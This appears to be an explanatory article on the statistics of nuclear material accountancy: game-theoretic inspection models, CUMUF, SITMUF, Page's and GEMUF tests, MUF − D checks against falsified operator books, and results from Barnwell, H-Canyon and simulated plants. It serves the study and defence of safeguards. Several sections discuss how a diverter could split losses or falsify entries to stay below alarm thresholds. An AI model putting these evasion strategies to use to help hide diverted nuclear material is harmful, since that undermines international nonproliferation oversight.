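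The proof that neither side can do better is short. Suppose the inspector knew the plan m. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, the most powerful test would then use the quantity

m′Σ⁻¹MUF

where MUF is the list of observed values. If m is proportional to Σ1, then Σ and its inverse cancel, and what remains is the plain sum of the MUFs. CUMUF is therefore the inspector's best reply to the worst-case plan. The operator has no better reply to CUMUF either, because the sum depends only on the total taken and not on how the operator divides it. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies an equilibrium. The detection probability has the same form as for a single balance, with the standard deviation of CUMUF in place of σMUF.

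The second part of the solution determines the false alarm probability and how often the operator diverts. The inspector chooses a test that leaves the operator indifferent between diverting and complying, and in equilibrium the operator sometimes diverts and sometimes complies.

### When timing matters

The simple game leaves out early detection and does not let the operator change plans. Avenhaus and Zamir add both in a two-period version. The operator takes some fraction of the critical amount in the first period, and then both sides see the first MUF. The inspector can raise an alarm at once or wait. If there is no alarm, the operator can take the rest or stop. The inspector receives an extra penalty of d times the fraction taken in the first period, because that material has been missing for longer.

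The equations were too complicated to solve by hand, so the solutions are numerical. The table shows three of them, with a = 0.8, b = 2 and a correlation of −0.6 between the two MUFs. In this version, b is the operator's loss from any alarm, including a false one. The published numbers fit a plant where σMUF for one period equals the critical amount, which would make the plant hard to inspect.

| Penalty for lateness, d | Share taken in first period | First alarm threshold | False alarm probability | Detection probability |
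|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 3.28 σMUF | 8.0% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 2.27 σMUF | 8.5% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 1.72 σMUF | 10.6% | 40% |

As early detection becomes more valuable, the inspector lowers the first threshold and the operator moves more of the diversion into the second period. These changes largely offset each other, so the probability of detection stays at about 40%, though false alarms become somewhat more common. With a false alarm probability of 10.6%, a test on the total alone would have detected the diversion 45% of the time, so the option of an early alarm reduces the probability of detection by about five percentage points here.

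In these solutions the operator never uses the option to stop. Avenhaus and Zamir show that the first MUF at which the operator would give up is also the one at which the inspector raises the alarm, which ends the game.

Harsher penalties make diversion less likely, but they also make any diversion more likely to go undetected. With d at 0.05, raising b from 0.4 to 6 cuts the probability of diversion from 87% to 41%. With fewer diversions, a larger share of alarms would be false, so the inspector relaxes the test. The false alarm probability falls from 50% to 1.7%, and the share of diversions that go undetected rises from 14% to 84%.

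These percentages come from invented payoffs, so they are not estimates of what any state would do. The model also has only two periods. Avenhaus and Zamir conjecture, but do not prove, that similar strategies would be best with more periods. They also looked for solutions in which the diverter has only one plan for the first period.

Whatever the exact numbers, the equilibrium test leaves the operator indifferent between diverting and complying, so a slightly stricter test makes compliance the better choice. Avenhaus, Akira Okada and Zamir found in an earlier paper that if the inspector announces a test in advance and is bound by it, the operator complies in the only equilibrium.

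### Near-real-time accountancy

Near-real-time accountancy means closing a balance every few days or weeks while the plant keeps running. Staff measure or estimate what is inside the equipment instead of emptying it. According to Burr's *Material Balance Areas and Frequencies For Large Reprocessing Plants*, large plants will probably miss the IAEA's goal for detecting slow diversion over a year, but frequent balances over small areas are attractive because each has much less uncertainty.

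An international workshop organised by the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre collected statistical tests for this kind of accounting between 1980 and 1982. According to Avenhaus and colleagues, inspectors face a conflict because waiting longer to decide gives a higher probability of detection, but a timely alarm requires an early decision.

A simple compromise is to compare CUMUF with a threshold after every period instead of only at the end. Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm, so the thresholds have to be higher. This lowers the probability of detecting a loss, but the reduction can be small. For two periods at the model plant, checking the running total twice lowers the detection probability for a loss of 20 kg from 95% to between 93% and 94%. Over 60 periods with an almost even loss, the reduction is always less than ten percentage points.

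Most tests will eventually give a false alarm if they run indefinitely, so designers often set the average time between false alarms instead of the probability of one. If each balance had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be one every 20 balances on average, or every 100 working days at the model plant. But the IAEA also has to state at regular intervals whether material is missing, which is hard to do with a test that has no end. Burr and Hamada call testing over fixed periods period-driven and open-ended testing data-driven, and argue that the data-driven approach suits near-real-time accountancy. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, a later paper by Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), combines the two.

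### Removing the correlation

Most tests for frequent balances are easier to use on independent values, so analysts often transform the MUFs first. The idea goes back to K. B. Stewart, who in 1958 questioned the rule that each period should open with the measured inventory. The book inventory is also an estimate of the material present, so Stewart proposed opening each period with a weighted average of the two, giving more weight to the more precise one.

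Suppose the books show 100 kg with a standard deviation of 2 kg, and the measurement shows 98 kg with a standard deviation of 1 kg. If the errors are independent, the book figure gets a weight of 20% and the measurement gets 80%. The next period then opens at 98.4 kg with a standard deviation of 0.89 kg, which is smaller than that of either figure. If flow errors are also independent from one period to the next, the MUFs from Stewart's method are uncorrelated.

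The modern version works for any pattern of correlation. Analysts use the earlier MUFs to predict the next one, subtract the prediction from the observed value, and divide the difference by its standard deviation. The result is the standardised independent transformed MUF, or SITMUF. If no material is lost, each value has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

For example, suppose σMUF is 4 kg in both periods, the correlation is −0.5 and the first MUF is 6 kg. The predicted second MUF is −0.5 × 6, or −3 kg, because the inventory taken between the two periods was probably measured too low. If the second MUF is 2 kg, it is 5 kg above the prediction. This difference has a standard deviation of 4 × √(1 − 0.5²), or 3.46 kg, so the SITMUF value is 5 / 3.46, or 1.4. That is more suspicious than the second MUF looks on its own, at 0.5 standard deviations above zero.

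Sandia Labs lists two advantages of SITMUF. Its alarm thresholds depend only on the number of periods, so analysts don't have to recalculate them for each plant's covariances. The detection probability also tends to rise over time as the estimate of the covariance matrix improves.

### Page's test, step by step

The British statistician E. S. Page published his test in 1954 for quality control in factories, where a manager wants to know as soon as possible that a process has changed. Safeguards analysts usually apply it to SITMUF values. Sandia Labs' *Page’s trend test* gives the calculation, which starts with P₀ = 0 and repeats for every balance:

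1. Close the balance and calculate the new MUF.
2. Transform it into a SITMUF value, yᵢ, using the covariance matrix and all earlier MUFs.
3. Calculate Pᵢ = max(Pᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k, 0).
4. Raise an alarm if Pᵢ is greater than h. Otherwise wait for the next balance.

The constant k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Subtracting it each period keeps P near zero when nothing is missing. The rule of thumb is to set k to half the loss per period that inspectors want to detect, measured in standard deviations, so k is smaller for slow losses than for abrupt ones. The threshold h controls the rate of false alarms.

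With the invented values k = 0.5 and h = 3.5, the false alarm probability over 12 balances is roughly 5%.

| Month | SITMUF | Running total | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.9 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −1.1 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Page's test raises the alarm in month 9, though no single value is close to the 2.63 that a separate monthly test would require. The running total is still below the year-end threshold of 5.7 because the negative values in months 2 and 4 lower it. Page's test discards those values, since P can't fall below zero. That makes it better than CUMUF at detecting a loss that begins partway through the year.

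It also gives an earlier warning. With a steady loss of 0.95σ a month and independent errors, this version takes about eight months on average to raise an alarm. By then the diverter has taken 7.6σ of the planned 11.4σ. However, this version is less likely to detect the loss by the end of the year than CUMUF, which has a 95% chance of doing so and is the best possible test against an even loss.

Page's test is a cumulative sum, or "cusum", test. Inspectors can run two versions of it side by side, one with a small k and one with a large k. Burr and Hamada (2014) apply a joint test from this family to SITMUF values.

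### GEMUF

The name GEMUF comes from the German *geschätzter*, meaning estimated. This test starts from the Neyman–Pearson quantity m′Σ⁻¹MUF, which requires the pattern of the loss. Since inspectors don't know m, they use the observed MUFs as an estimate of it:

Z = MUF′Σ⁻¹MUF

When the balances are independent and have equal σ, Z is the sum of the squared MUFs divided by σ². It is large whenever some of the MUFs are unusually far from zero, whatever the pattern. In the 12-month example, a single GEMUF test at the end of the year would detect the even loss of 11.4σ about 55% of the time, compared with 95% for CUMUF and 43% for the separate monthly tests. It would detect the one-month loss of 4.3σ about 83% of the time, compared with 34% for CUMUF and 95% for the monthly tests. For both losses, GEMUF's detection probability falls between those of the other two methods.

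One weakness is that squaring removes the sign, so apparent gains also raise Z. A single MUF is also a poor estimate of the loss in its period. Sandia Labs' *GEMUF* describes a version that averages each MUF with the two before and the two after it, giving the middle one three times the weight of each of the others. Averaging reduces the variance but introduces a bias, and each result is delayed by two periods because it requires the next two balances.

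### No test is best against every pattern

Avenhaus and colleagues compared six procedures on their model plant over 60 periods, each set to a total false alarm probability of 5%. The table shows two of them next to the highest detection probability any test could reach if the inspectors knew the diversion pattern. This version of Page's test uses transformed MUFs and raises an alarm for apparent gains as well as losses.

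| Loss | Best possible | CUMUF after each period | Page's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg, almost evenly in all 60 periods | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| 50 kg, evenly in periods 11 to 50 | over 99% | 7% | 96% |
| 50 kg, in periods 10–15 and 35–40 | over 99% | 9% | over 99% |
| 500 kg, almost evenly in all 60 periods | 94% | 90% | 26% |

The total loss is the same in the first two rows, but skipping the first ten periods and the last ten takes the diverter from nearly undetectable to nearly certain to be caught. This is because the model assumes that calibration errors stay constant for all 60 periods, so they shift every MUF by the same amount. A loss that is equal in every period does the same, which makes it look exactly like a calibration error. If the loss starts or stops partway through, some MUFs differ from the others, and a constant calibration error cannot cause that.

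This also explains why Page's test on transformed values does so badly against a steady loss, even one of 500 kg. The transformation predicts each MUF from the earlier ones and subtracts the prediction. If the earlier MUFs have all been high, the prediction is high too, and subtracting it removes most of the loss.

The timing of the alarms shows the same effect. When 50 kg disappeared evenly between periods 21 and 60, Page's test raised the alarm in period 31 or 32 on average, when about 14 kg was missing. When the loss ran from period 1 to period 40, the alarm came around period 50 on average. The test reacted mainly to the drop in MUF after the diversion ended, when all 50 kg was already missing.

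Avenhaus and colleagues therefore recommend using two tests, one on the cumulative sum and one on the transformed values. Inspectors could allow each a false alarm probability of 2.5%, which keeps the total at or below 5%. They warn against running every available test at once, because false alarms would become too frequent. Even these two tests would be unlikely to detect 50 kg taken evenly from start to finish, since no test on these balances has more than a 9% chance of detecting it.

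The good results for Page's test also depend on knowing the covariance matrix exactly, and Avenhaus and colleagues left open how well the test would perform without that knowledge. If staff recalibrated an instrument in period 30, the MUFs could shift as they would if a diversion had begun. Sandia Labs calls GEMUF very sensitive to errors in the matrix. Burr and Hamada, in *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*, describe the matrix as the key quantity that determines the probability of detecting a loss, and they use plant data to improve the estimate. CUMUF needs less information, since its threshold requires only the standard deviation of the total.

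All the calculations for the model plant also assume that the operator reports its measurements honestly.

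## When the operator falsifies the figures

MUF is calculated from the operator's own measurements. An operator who removes 8 kg of plutonium and records it as still in the store will report a MUF close to zero, and no test on MUF or CUMUF will detect the removal. According to *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, domestic safeguards ignore the possibility that a plant might alter its accounts to hide a diversion, while the IAEA's international safeguards have to allow for it. IAEA inspectors therefore remeasure a sample of the material themselves.

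### Honest books and false books

The IAEA glossary distinguishes two ways to conceal a loss. In *diversion into MUF*, the operator removes material and lets the records show that it is gone. The loss appears in the MUF, and the operator hopes σMUF is large enough to hide it. In *diversion into D*, the operator removes material but leaves the records unchanged, so some containers hold less than the recorded amount. Inspectors can find this loss only by measuring the containers and comparing their figures with the operator's. D is the difference between the two sets of figures.

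*Integrated International Safeguards Concepts for Fuel Reprocessing* (Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues, 1981) groups the possible false entries into understated inputs, overstated outputs and an overstated current inventory. If an operator overstates what left one material balance area, the input to the next area is overstated too, so inspectors have to compare the areas with each other.

Some entries can hide a loss because inspectors have no measurements of their own to check them against. The glossary calls measured discards, transfers to waste, nuclear losses and corrections to earlier declarations *MUF tuners* because an operator could use them to bring the MUF to a chosen value if nobody verifies them. A false waste entry, for example, lowers the book inventory and therefore the MUF. The IAEA counts this as a form of diversion into MUF, even though the operator has falsified the books.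 Its analysts verify such entries and look for unusual trends in them over time.

### Finding a falsified can

Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, and the operator has taken 8 kg without changing the books. The number of cans that inspectors should check comes from the formula in the first section:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here D is the number of falsified items, not the difference D. If the operator emptied four cans, D is 4, and the inspectors must check 44 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If the operator took 0.1 kg from each of 80 cans, D is 80 and the formula gives three cans. Three cans chosen at random have a 99% chance of including a falsified one, because the formula overestimates the sample needed when many items are falsified. A closer approximation in the technical manual of the IAEA (1982) gives two cans.

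But each falsified can is short by only 5%, and the inspectors have to detect that shortfall. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains how the agency calculates the chance that they will. Inspectors treat an item as defective if it measures more than three standard deviations below its declared value. If the instrument's standard deviation is 5%, a can declared to hold 2 kg must measure below 1.7 kg to count as defective. A can that really holds 1.9 kg will measure that low only 1.8% of the time.

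The table applies their formula to the 80 falsified cans, assuming that all measurement error is random.

| Standard deviation of instrument | Chance of recognising a can 5% short | Detection with 3 cans | Detection with 44 cans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 30% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 4% | 47% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 1% | 14% |

A limit of two standard deviations would catch more of these cans. But if nothing were missing, 44 measurements would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time, compared with about 6% with a limit of three.

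The IAEA sorts falsified items by how much is missing. An item has a *gross defect* if all or most of the declared material is gone, a *partial defect* if some fraction of it remains, and a *bias defect* if only a small fraction is gone. The emptied cans have gross defects and the cans that are 5% short have bias defects. Inspectors can detect a gross defect with a crude test. According to the IAEA manual, tipping a container to judge whether its weight is about right may be enough. But only a few items may have gross defects, so inspectors need a large sample. Detecting bias defects requires a precise instrument, but if the total amount missing is large compared with the contents of one item, many items must have defects and a small sample is enough.

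Inspectors therefore use more than one method. The manual's planning rule assumes that a rough instrument misses any shortage smaller than four standard deviations. Under this rule, an operator facing a 5% instrument could take 0.4 kg from each can unnoticed and would need to falsify 20 cans to get 8 kg. The formula then gives 11 cans to measure precisely, in addition to the 44 rough checks. With a 1% instrument, those 11 measurements would also almost certainly reveal the loss of 0.1 kg from each of 80 cans.

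Since inspectors don't know which pattern to expect, the IAEA calculates the detection probability for many possible numbers of falsified items and reports the lowest. With only the 44 rough checks at 5%, the lowest value in the example is 38%, for a loss spread evenly over all 100 cans, compared with 90% for emptied cans. The calculation also assumes that the operator takes the same amount from every falsified item. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* reports a test of that assumption, which suggested that the effectiveness of measurements against partial defects is considerably more complex than the assumption implies.

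### Adding up the differences

A can-by-can test ignores any shortage below its limit, even if every can in the sample shows one. Inspectors can look for such a pattern by averaging the differences between the operator's figures and their own, and multiplying by the number of items in the store. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, give the formula:

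D = N × Σ(O − I)/n

O is the operator's figure for an item, I is the inspector's, and the sum runs over the n items in the sample. If the operator's figures for 11 sampled cans are higher than the inspector's by 0.08 kg on average, the estimated total difference for all 100 cans is 8 kg.

When errors do not depend on the size of the item, the variance of D is

σD² = N²(σR²/n + σS²)

where σR and σS are the random and systematic errors of operator and inspector combined. Suppose these are 0.8% and 0.6% of a 2 kg can, or 16 grams and 12 grams. With 11 measurements, σD is 1.29 kg. Measuring all 100 cans would reduce it only to 1.21 kg, because the systematic error remains.

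With an alarm set at three times σD, or 3.9 kg, D would almost certainly reveal the loss of 8 kg taken evenly from the cans in this store. In a store of 1,000 such cans, the same loss would be 8 grams per can. The systematic error alone would then make σD at least 12 kg, and neither D nor the can-by-can test would be likely to reveal the loss.

*The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-byitem tests* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2023) reports that the IAEA's sampling plans currently assume only item-by-item tests, although D is better at detecting bias defects, and examines whether using both would allow smaller samples. If one percentage point of the 5% error in the 44 rough measurements is systematic, applying D to those measurements detects 8 kg taken evenly from all 100 cans about 59% of the time, compared with 38% for the can-by-can test.

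### The inspectors' own estimate of MUF

To cover a whole material balance, inspectors calculate a difference for each group of similar items, which the IAEA calls a stratum. They add the differences for the opening inventory and receipts and subtract those for shipments and the closing inventory, as in the MUF formula. Subtracting the result, D, from MUF replaces the operator's figures with the inspectors', so MUF − D is the inspectors' own estimate of the material unaccounted for. Where they have measured nothing in a stratum, they have to use the operator's figure.

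The IAEA manual illustrates this with a plant that opens with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800. It should therefore have 700 left, but the operator has removed 100. If inspectors measure everything without error, the results are:

| Books | Shipments recorded | Closing inventory recorded | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 800 | 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| False closing inventory | 800 | 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
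| Partly false | 820 | 630 | 50 | −50 | 100 |

MUF − D is 100 however the operator divides the loss between MUF and false entries. It depends only on the total loss, as CUMUF does when a loss is spread over time. *International safeguards for a MOX facility* describes applying tests for sequences of MUFs to sequences of MUF − D, to detect an operator who falsifies the books over many periods.

For real inspectors, this protection comes with a larger measurement error. For a plant that makes mixed uranium-plutonium fuel, the manual gives a σMUF of 3.28 kg of plutonium and a standard deviation for MUF − D of 4.59 kg. By the 3.29 rule, the detection limit is 10.8 kg if the inspectors trust the operator's figures and 15.1 kg if they do not.

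Hakkila and colleagues found a smaller cost for the reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. They calculated the chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within seven days, either from the inspectors' own data or by combining those data with operator's figures that might be false:

| Part of the plant | Inspectors' data only | With unverified operator data |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical separation | 97% | 94% |
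| Cutting and dissolving fuel | 64% | 56% |
| Plutonium nitrate storage | 26% | 21% |

These figures assume that the inspectors can measure as accurately as the operator, or can verify the operator's measurement and use it as their own. Otherwise the probabilities are lower. In the storage area, the large quantity of plutonium was a much bigger obstacle than the risk of false data.

### Falsification changes the statistics themselves

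The formula for σD applies when the operator is honest and the differences in the sample come only from measurement error. If the operator has falsified the figures for some cans and not others, D also depends on which cans the inspectors choose. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that this increases the standard deviations of both D and MUF − D, and that under some conditions their distributions are far from normal. Detection probabilities calculated in the usual way can then be "far too optimistic".

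The store of 100 cans shows how large the error can be. Suppose the operator has emptied four cans and the inspectors take precise measurements of 11. D averages 8 kg, the true loss. With a σD of 1.29 kg and the alarm at 3.9 kg, the usual calculation gives a detection probability of 99.9%.

But there is a 62% chance that none of the 11 cans is empty, and D is then close to zero. If one is empty, D is about 18 kg, and if two are, it is about 36 kg. D is hardly ever near 8 kg. The true detection probability is 38%, the chance of picking at least one empty can. Raising the standard deviation to its correct value of 11.3 kg is not enough, because a normal distribution with that spread still gives a detection probability of 64%.

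Here the 44 rough checks would probably catch what D misses, since they have a 90% chance of finding an empty can. Falsification distorts D less when it is smaller or spread more evenly across the cans. With 0.1 kg missing from each of 80 cans, the standard deviation rises to about 1.7 kg, and D still detects the loss about 99% of the time.

IAEA planners have allowed for the extra spread by multiplying the random variance by an inflation factor. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, objects that choosing this factor is problematic because the diverter controls it. He describes how to calculate the smallest sample adequate against a diverter who deliberately increases the spread.

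### When the operator splits the loss

An operator can also let part of the loss show in MUF and hide the rest with false entries, keeping both MUF and D below their alarm thresholds. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975), in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, therefore judge a pair of tests by the lowest detection probability that any split can produce. They call this minimum the "guaranteed probability of detection" when the inspectors have chosen the best thresholds for the two tests.

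The manual's mixed-fuel plant gives an idea of what splitting achieves. Its σD is 5.23 kg, and its MUF and D have a correlation of 0.50. Suppose 15 kg is missing, and the inspectors either test MUF and D separately, with equal false alarm probabilities, or make a single test on MUF − D. In both cases the total false alarm probability is 5%. If the falsification is even enough to leave σD unchanged, the approximate detection probabilities are:

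| Where the operator hides 15 kg | Separate tests on MUF and D | One test on MUF − D |
|---|---|---|
| All in MUF | over 99% | 95% |
| All in D | 83% | 95% |
| About 4 kg in MUF and 11 kg in D | 72% | 95% |

The separate tests are slightly better if the whole loss is in MUF, but the single test does not get worse when the operator splits the loss between MUF and D. The manual favors MUF − D because it has a higher probability of detection. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic note that separate tests have a practical advantage, because an alarm on MUF or on D immediately gives investigators an idea of where the discrepancy comes from. Another option is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the data fit an honest plant and a dishonest one. *Use of (D, MUF) and maximum-likelihood methods for detecting falsification and diversion* reports that this test outperforms the separate tests when an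 operator uses both routes.

Even the best of these figures is for a loss of almost two significant quantities. At this plant, the test on MUF − D has only a 54% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg.

The operator can also spread false entries over several strata. The 1982 manual argues that this brings no advantage. Suppose inspectors make the sample in each stratum large enough that, if the full amount were falsified there, they would miss it with probability β. They then miss a share s of that amount with probability β^s. The shares add up to one, so the probability of missing all of them, which is the product of these probabilities, is again β. But this assumes that inspectors recognise every falsified item they select. Bevill and colleagues allowed for measurement error in a hypothetical store with four strata of plutonium. The chance of detecting 8 kg taken from any single stratum was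 at least 90.8%, but the best split they found for the diverter reduced it to 84.6%.

All these probabilities also depend on inspectors having access to the material and sound data of their own. According to the manual, MUF − D cannot reveal material that the operator removes before offering it for inspection, so inspectors need other checks, such as comparing a shipper's figures with the receiver's. Hakkila and colleagues expected that protecting the measurements at Barnwell from tampering would require extensive surveillance, but they knew of no accepted method for calculating how well it would work.

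## What simulated plants and plant trials have shown

Evidence on how well tests for detecting diversion work comes from computer simulation and from trials with uranium or other stand-ins for plutonium, because nobody can divert plutonium from a working plant to check them.

A trial uses real pipes and instruments, so it includes faults that nobody would have thought to put in a model. But it can cover only a few removals. If a test detected seven removals out of seven, its true detection probability could still be as low as 65%, because a test with that probability would detect all seven about one time in 20. The false alarm probability is even harder to check, because a rate of 5% a year means one false alarm every 20 years on average, and a trial lasts a few weeks.

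A simulation can cover thousands of years of operation. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, explains how to do this with Sandia's accountancy software. Analysts simulate many runs with no loss and set the alarm threshold so that few of them exceed it. They then simulate many runs with a loss and count how many raise the alarm. That number depends on the random and systematic errors they assume.

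### Uranium runs at Barnwell

Allied-General Nuclear Services, which owned the Barnwell plant, began developing a computerised accounting system there in 1977. Its early experiments covered the whole process, but by 1980 funding cuts had forced the company to switch to cheaper, week-long "miniruns", in which staff circulated 400 to 500 kg of natural uranium through the plutonium purification section in a closed loop. *Demonstration of Near-Real-Time Accounting at the AGNS Barnwell Plant* (Cobb, Dayem and Baker, 1981) reports on the first five miniruns.

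Most of the instruments were for controlling the process, not accounting for material. None could directly measure the uranium inside the four pulsed columns, the tall vessels in which acid and solvent mix. Staff estimated it from the concentrations in the feed, product and waste streams, multiplying each by a constant specific to the column. When they drained the columns after two of the runs, they found that the estimates were accurate to between 5% and 25% for single columns and about 10% for all four together.

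The first two runs were for debugging and baseline data. In the other three, staff removed uranium on purpose:

| Run | Type of test | Abrupt removals | Slow removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Announced | 17, of 0.25 to 5 kg | 4, at 0.2 to 0.6 kg per hour |
| 4 | Accounting staff not told the timing | 3, of 0.3 to 1.2 kg | 2, at 0.5 kg per hour |
| 5 | Demonstration | 1, of 0.25 kg | 1, at 0.85 kg per hour |

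In one series from run 3, staff took 5.2, 2.6, 1.2, 0.65 and 0.26 kg from a storage tank. Only the two largest removals set off alarms on single balances. The system estimated those two losses at 6.0 and 3.1 kg, 15% and 19% too high, because the tank's concentration reading disagreed with the chemical analysis of the removed solution.

The cumulative sum was better than single balances at finding slow removals. In run 4, the cumulative sum for the area around the columns rose three times over 100 hours, and each rise produced a highly significant alarm. Two of the rises came from the deliberate removals. The third came from uranium that had escaped unmeasured into the waste, so the alarms correctly showed that uranium was missing but not whether someone had taken it. The only prominent feature in the single balances came from a faulty concentration reading.

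In run 5 a flowmeter had problems, so the analysts instead used the rate at which the feed tank emptied. They estimated that 24 kg had disappeared over 28 hours. Plant records later showed that staff had removed 21 kg over 25 hours.

These are good results, but the removals were large compared with the flow. The flow sheet for a later run specified 6 kg of uranium an hour, so a removal of 0.5 to 0.85 kg an hour would have been 8% to 14% of the flow. Someone who wanted 8 kg of plutonium a year from a plant that handles 7,500 kg a year would need to take only 0.1%. According to *Demonstration of near-real-time accounting*, which covers the runs of 1980 and 1981, a loss within one day had to reach 4 to 18 kg of uranium, or roughly 3% to 13% of a day's flow, for a 50% chance of detection. Cobb and colleagues also give selected examples, not a full count of hits, misses and false alarms, so a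 detection probability can't be calculated from their results.

### What later analysts made of the data

*Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA* (Beedgen, 1988) used data from run 6, in May 1981, to calculate 19 five-hour balances around the four columns. The assumed errors were far larger than those in a plant's official accounts. Random and systematic errors were 7% and 14% for the input, and 20% each for the uranium in the columns. With the plant running as designed, σMUF was 8.1 kg for a balance in which only 30 kg flowed through.

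Beedgen estimated that a loss spread evenly over all 19 balances would have to reach about 40 times σMUF for the CUMUF test to detect it with 95% probability. That is about 320 kg, more than half of the 570 kg that would pass through the columns in that time. Yet Cobb and colleagues had detected removals of about 6 kg from the same columns. Different assumptions about error probably explain part of the difference. The pattern of the loss also matters, because the removals in run 4 started and stopped partway through, and a constant calibration error cannot produce that pattern.

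Beedgen then tested the actual balances, with a false alarm probability of 5% for each test. CUMUF, GEMUF and Page's test raised no alarm. A related cumulative test raised an alarm in the eighth balance, but for an apparent gain of uranium. On average, the instruments measured more uranium leaving the columns than entering them, and a drift in that direction could hide a real loss.

The data also had a clear fault, because the inventory reading for one column had been zero for about 60 hours. Beedgen filled the gap with the last good reading, averaged the other inventory readings over five hours and assumed an inventory error of 25%. This removed the alarm, and so did leaving the data alone and raising the assumed inventory error from 20% to 60%, which was within the range the operator had given. Both changes are defensible, but an analyst who keeps widening the assumed error until the alarms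 stop will eventually miss real losses.

About 30 years after the trials, a team led by Los Alamos tried to reuse the data (Burr, DeMuth and colleagues, 2012, *Status Report for Development of Advanced Process Monitoring Concepts for IAEA Safeguards*). The team knew of no other unrestricted data with removals of known size, place and time. The electronic files could not be recovered, so the team traced the printed graphs of one run by hand. They had trouble finding the removals on the time axis, and shipments from one tank did not match receipts in the next. An engineer who had taken part in the trials could not explain the discrepancies. The most direct evidence that these methods work in a plant is therefore now hard to check, and the team concluded that realistic simulation was a better next step.

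### Gamma spectra from H-Canyon

Newer instruments measure the solution in the pipe, so operators don't have to wait for a laboratory sample. The 2012 report describes a small laboratory test that used neodymium in place of plutonium. Researchers ran an extraction process for 87 minutes, then diverted part of the feed for 47 minutes while optical sensors and flowmeters tracked the neodymium in each stream. They calculated a loss of 0.0030 moles, and the true loss was 0.0029 moles.

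The Multi-Isotope Process Monitor uses gamma rays, which it can measure from outside a pipe or tank. Its software learns the normal pattern of the gamma-ray spectrum and looks for departures from it. Researchers from the University of Tennessee and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory applied it to spectra from H-Canyon, a working reprocessing plant in South Carolina. They reduced each spectrum to a few main components and applied a sequential test to them. *Monitoring Aqueous Reprocessing Systems for Detection of Facility Misuse* (2019) reports that this method detected small, protracted diversions.

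The test used real spectra but notional diversions, so it included the ordinary variation of a working plant, which most simulations have to guess, but not the physical removal of any material. The method would also fail to detect someone draining off some of the solution. As Cipiti explains in *Advanced Reprocessing Plant Monitoring Systems*, such monitors react to changes in a stream's composition, and draining off some of the solution leaves the composition of the rest unchanged.

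### Sandia's simulated plant

Cipiti works at Sandia National Laboratories on a computer model of a whole reprocessing plant. The model tracks 99 chemical elements through every tank and pipe and includes more than 100 simulated measurements. Users can simulate the removal of material at any of 26 places. In *Fully Integrated Safeguards and Security for Reprocessing Plant Monitoring*, Cipiti, Durán and colleagues (2011) set the goal of raising an alarm before half a significant quantity, or 4 kg of plutonium, has been removed.

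Many of the runs met it. In one, a simulated diverter took 8 kg from a feed tank over 300 hours. Page's test on the volume of solution raised the alarm about 25 hours after the removal began, when less than 1 kg was missing. The test also detected a removal of 8 kg over 1,600 hours, which was only 0.1% of the solution passing through.

That is much better than any result calculated for a whole balance, largely because of how the model treats systematic error. The model draws each systematic error once and keeps it for the entire run, with no drift or recalibration. Before the diversion starts, the software has a learning period in which it estimates the resulting bias and subtracts it. A loss already under way during that period would look like part of the bias.

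Cipiti and colleagues also adjusted the alarm settings for different parts of the plant, and they ran the test only where they had programmed a diversion, to save computing time. Their published runs are examples of alarms, so they do not give a detection probability or false alarm rate for a plant that runs all the tests at once.

The model is more useful for comparing instruments. Cipiti varied the error in measuring plutonium at the front end of the plant, where used fuel arrives and dissolves, and looked for the slowest removal of 8 kg that the test could still detect:

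| Random and systematic error, each | Longest removal detected |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 4 hours |
| 5% | about 8 hours |
| 1% | about 320 hours |
| 0.5% | about 640 hours |

The jump between 5% and 1% comes from the size of the inventory. The front end of a large plant can hold 150 kg of plutonium, and 5% of that is 7.5 kg, almost as much as the diverter wants.

### Abrupt and protracted losses in the Los Alamos simulations

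Burr's group at Los Alamos estimated detection probabilities in a 2015 paper on hybrid testing, which compares a single test at the end of each year with a version of Page's test that runs without a break. The annual test has a false alarm probability of 5%, and Page's test gives one false alarm in about 20 years. Losses are expressed in units of σMUF for a year.

| Loss | Annual test | Page's test |
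|---|---|---|
| 3.3 σMUF in one balance period | 95% | 99% |
| 1.65 σMUF in one balance period | 50% | 96% |
| 3.3 σMUF spread over months 7 to 18 | 75% | 79% |

In the last row, the diversion spans two accounting years, with half the loss in each. Each half just reaches the annual threshold, so each year's test has a 50% chance of missing it, and both miss it 25% of the time. Using the two kinds of test together raised detection to 88%. It isn't clear how much the combination contributed, because elsewhere in the paper Burr and colleagues report 89% for Page's test alone.

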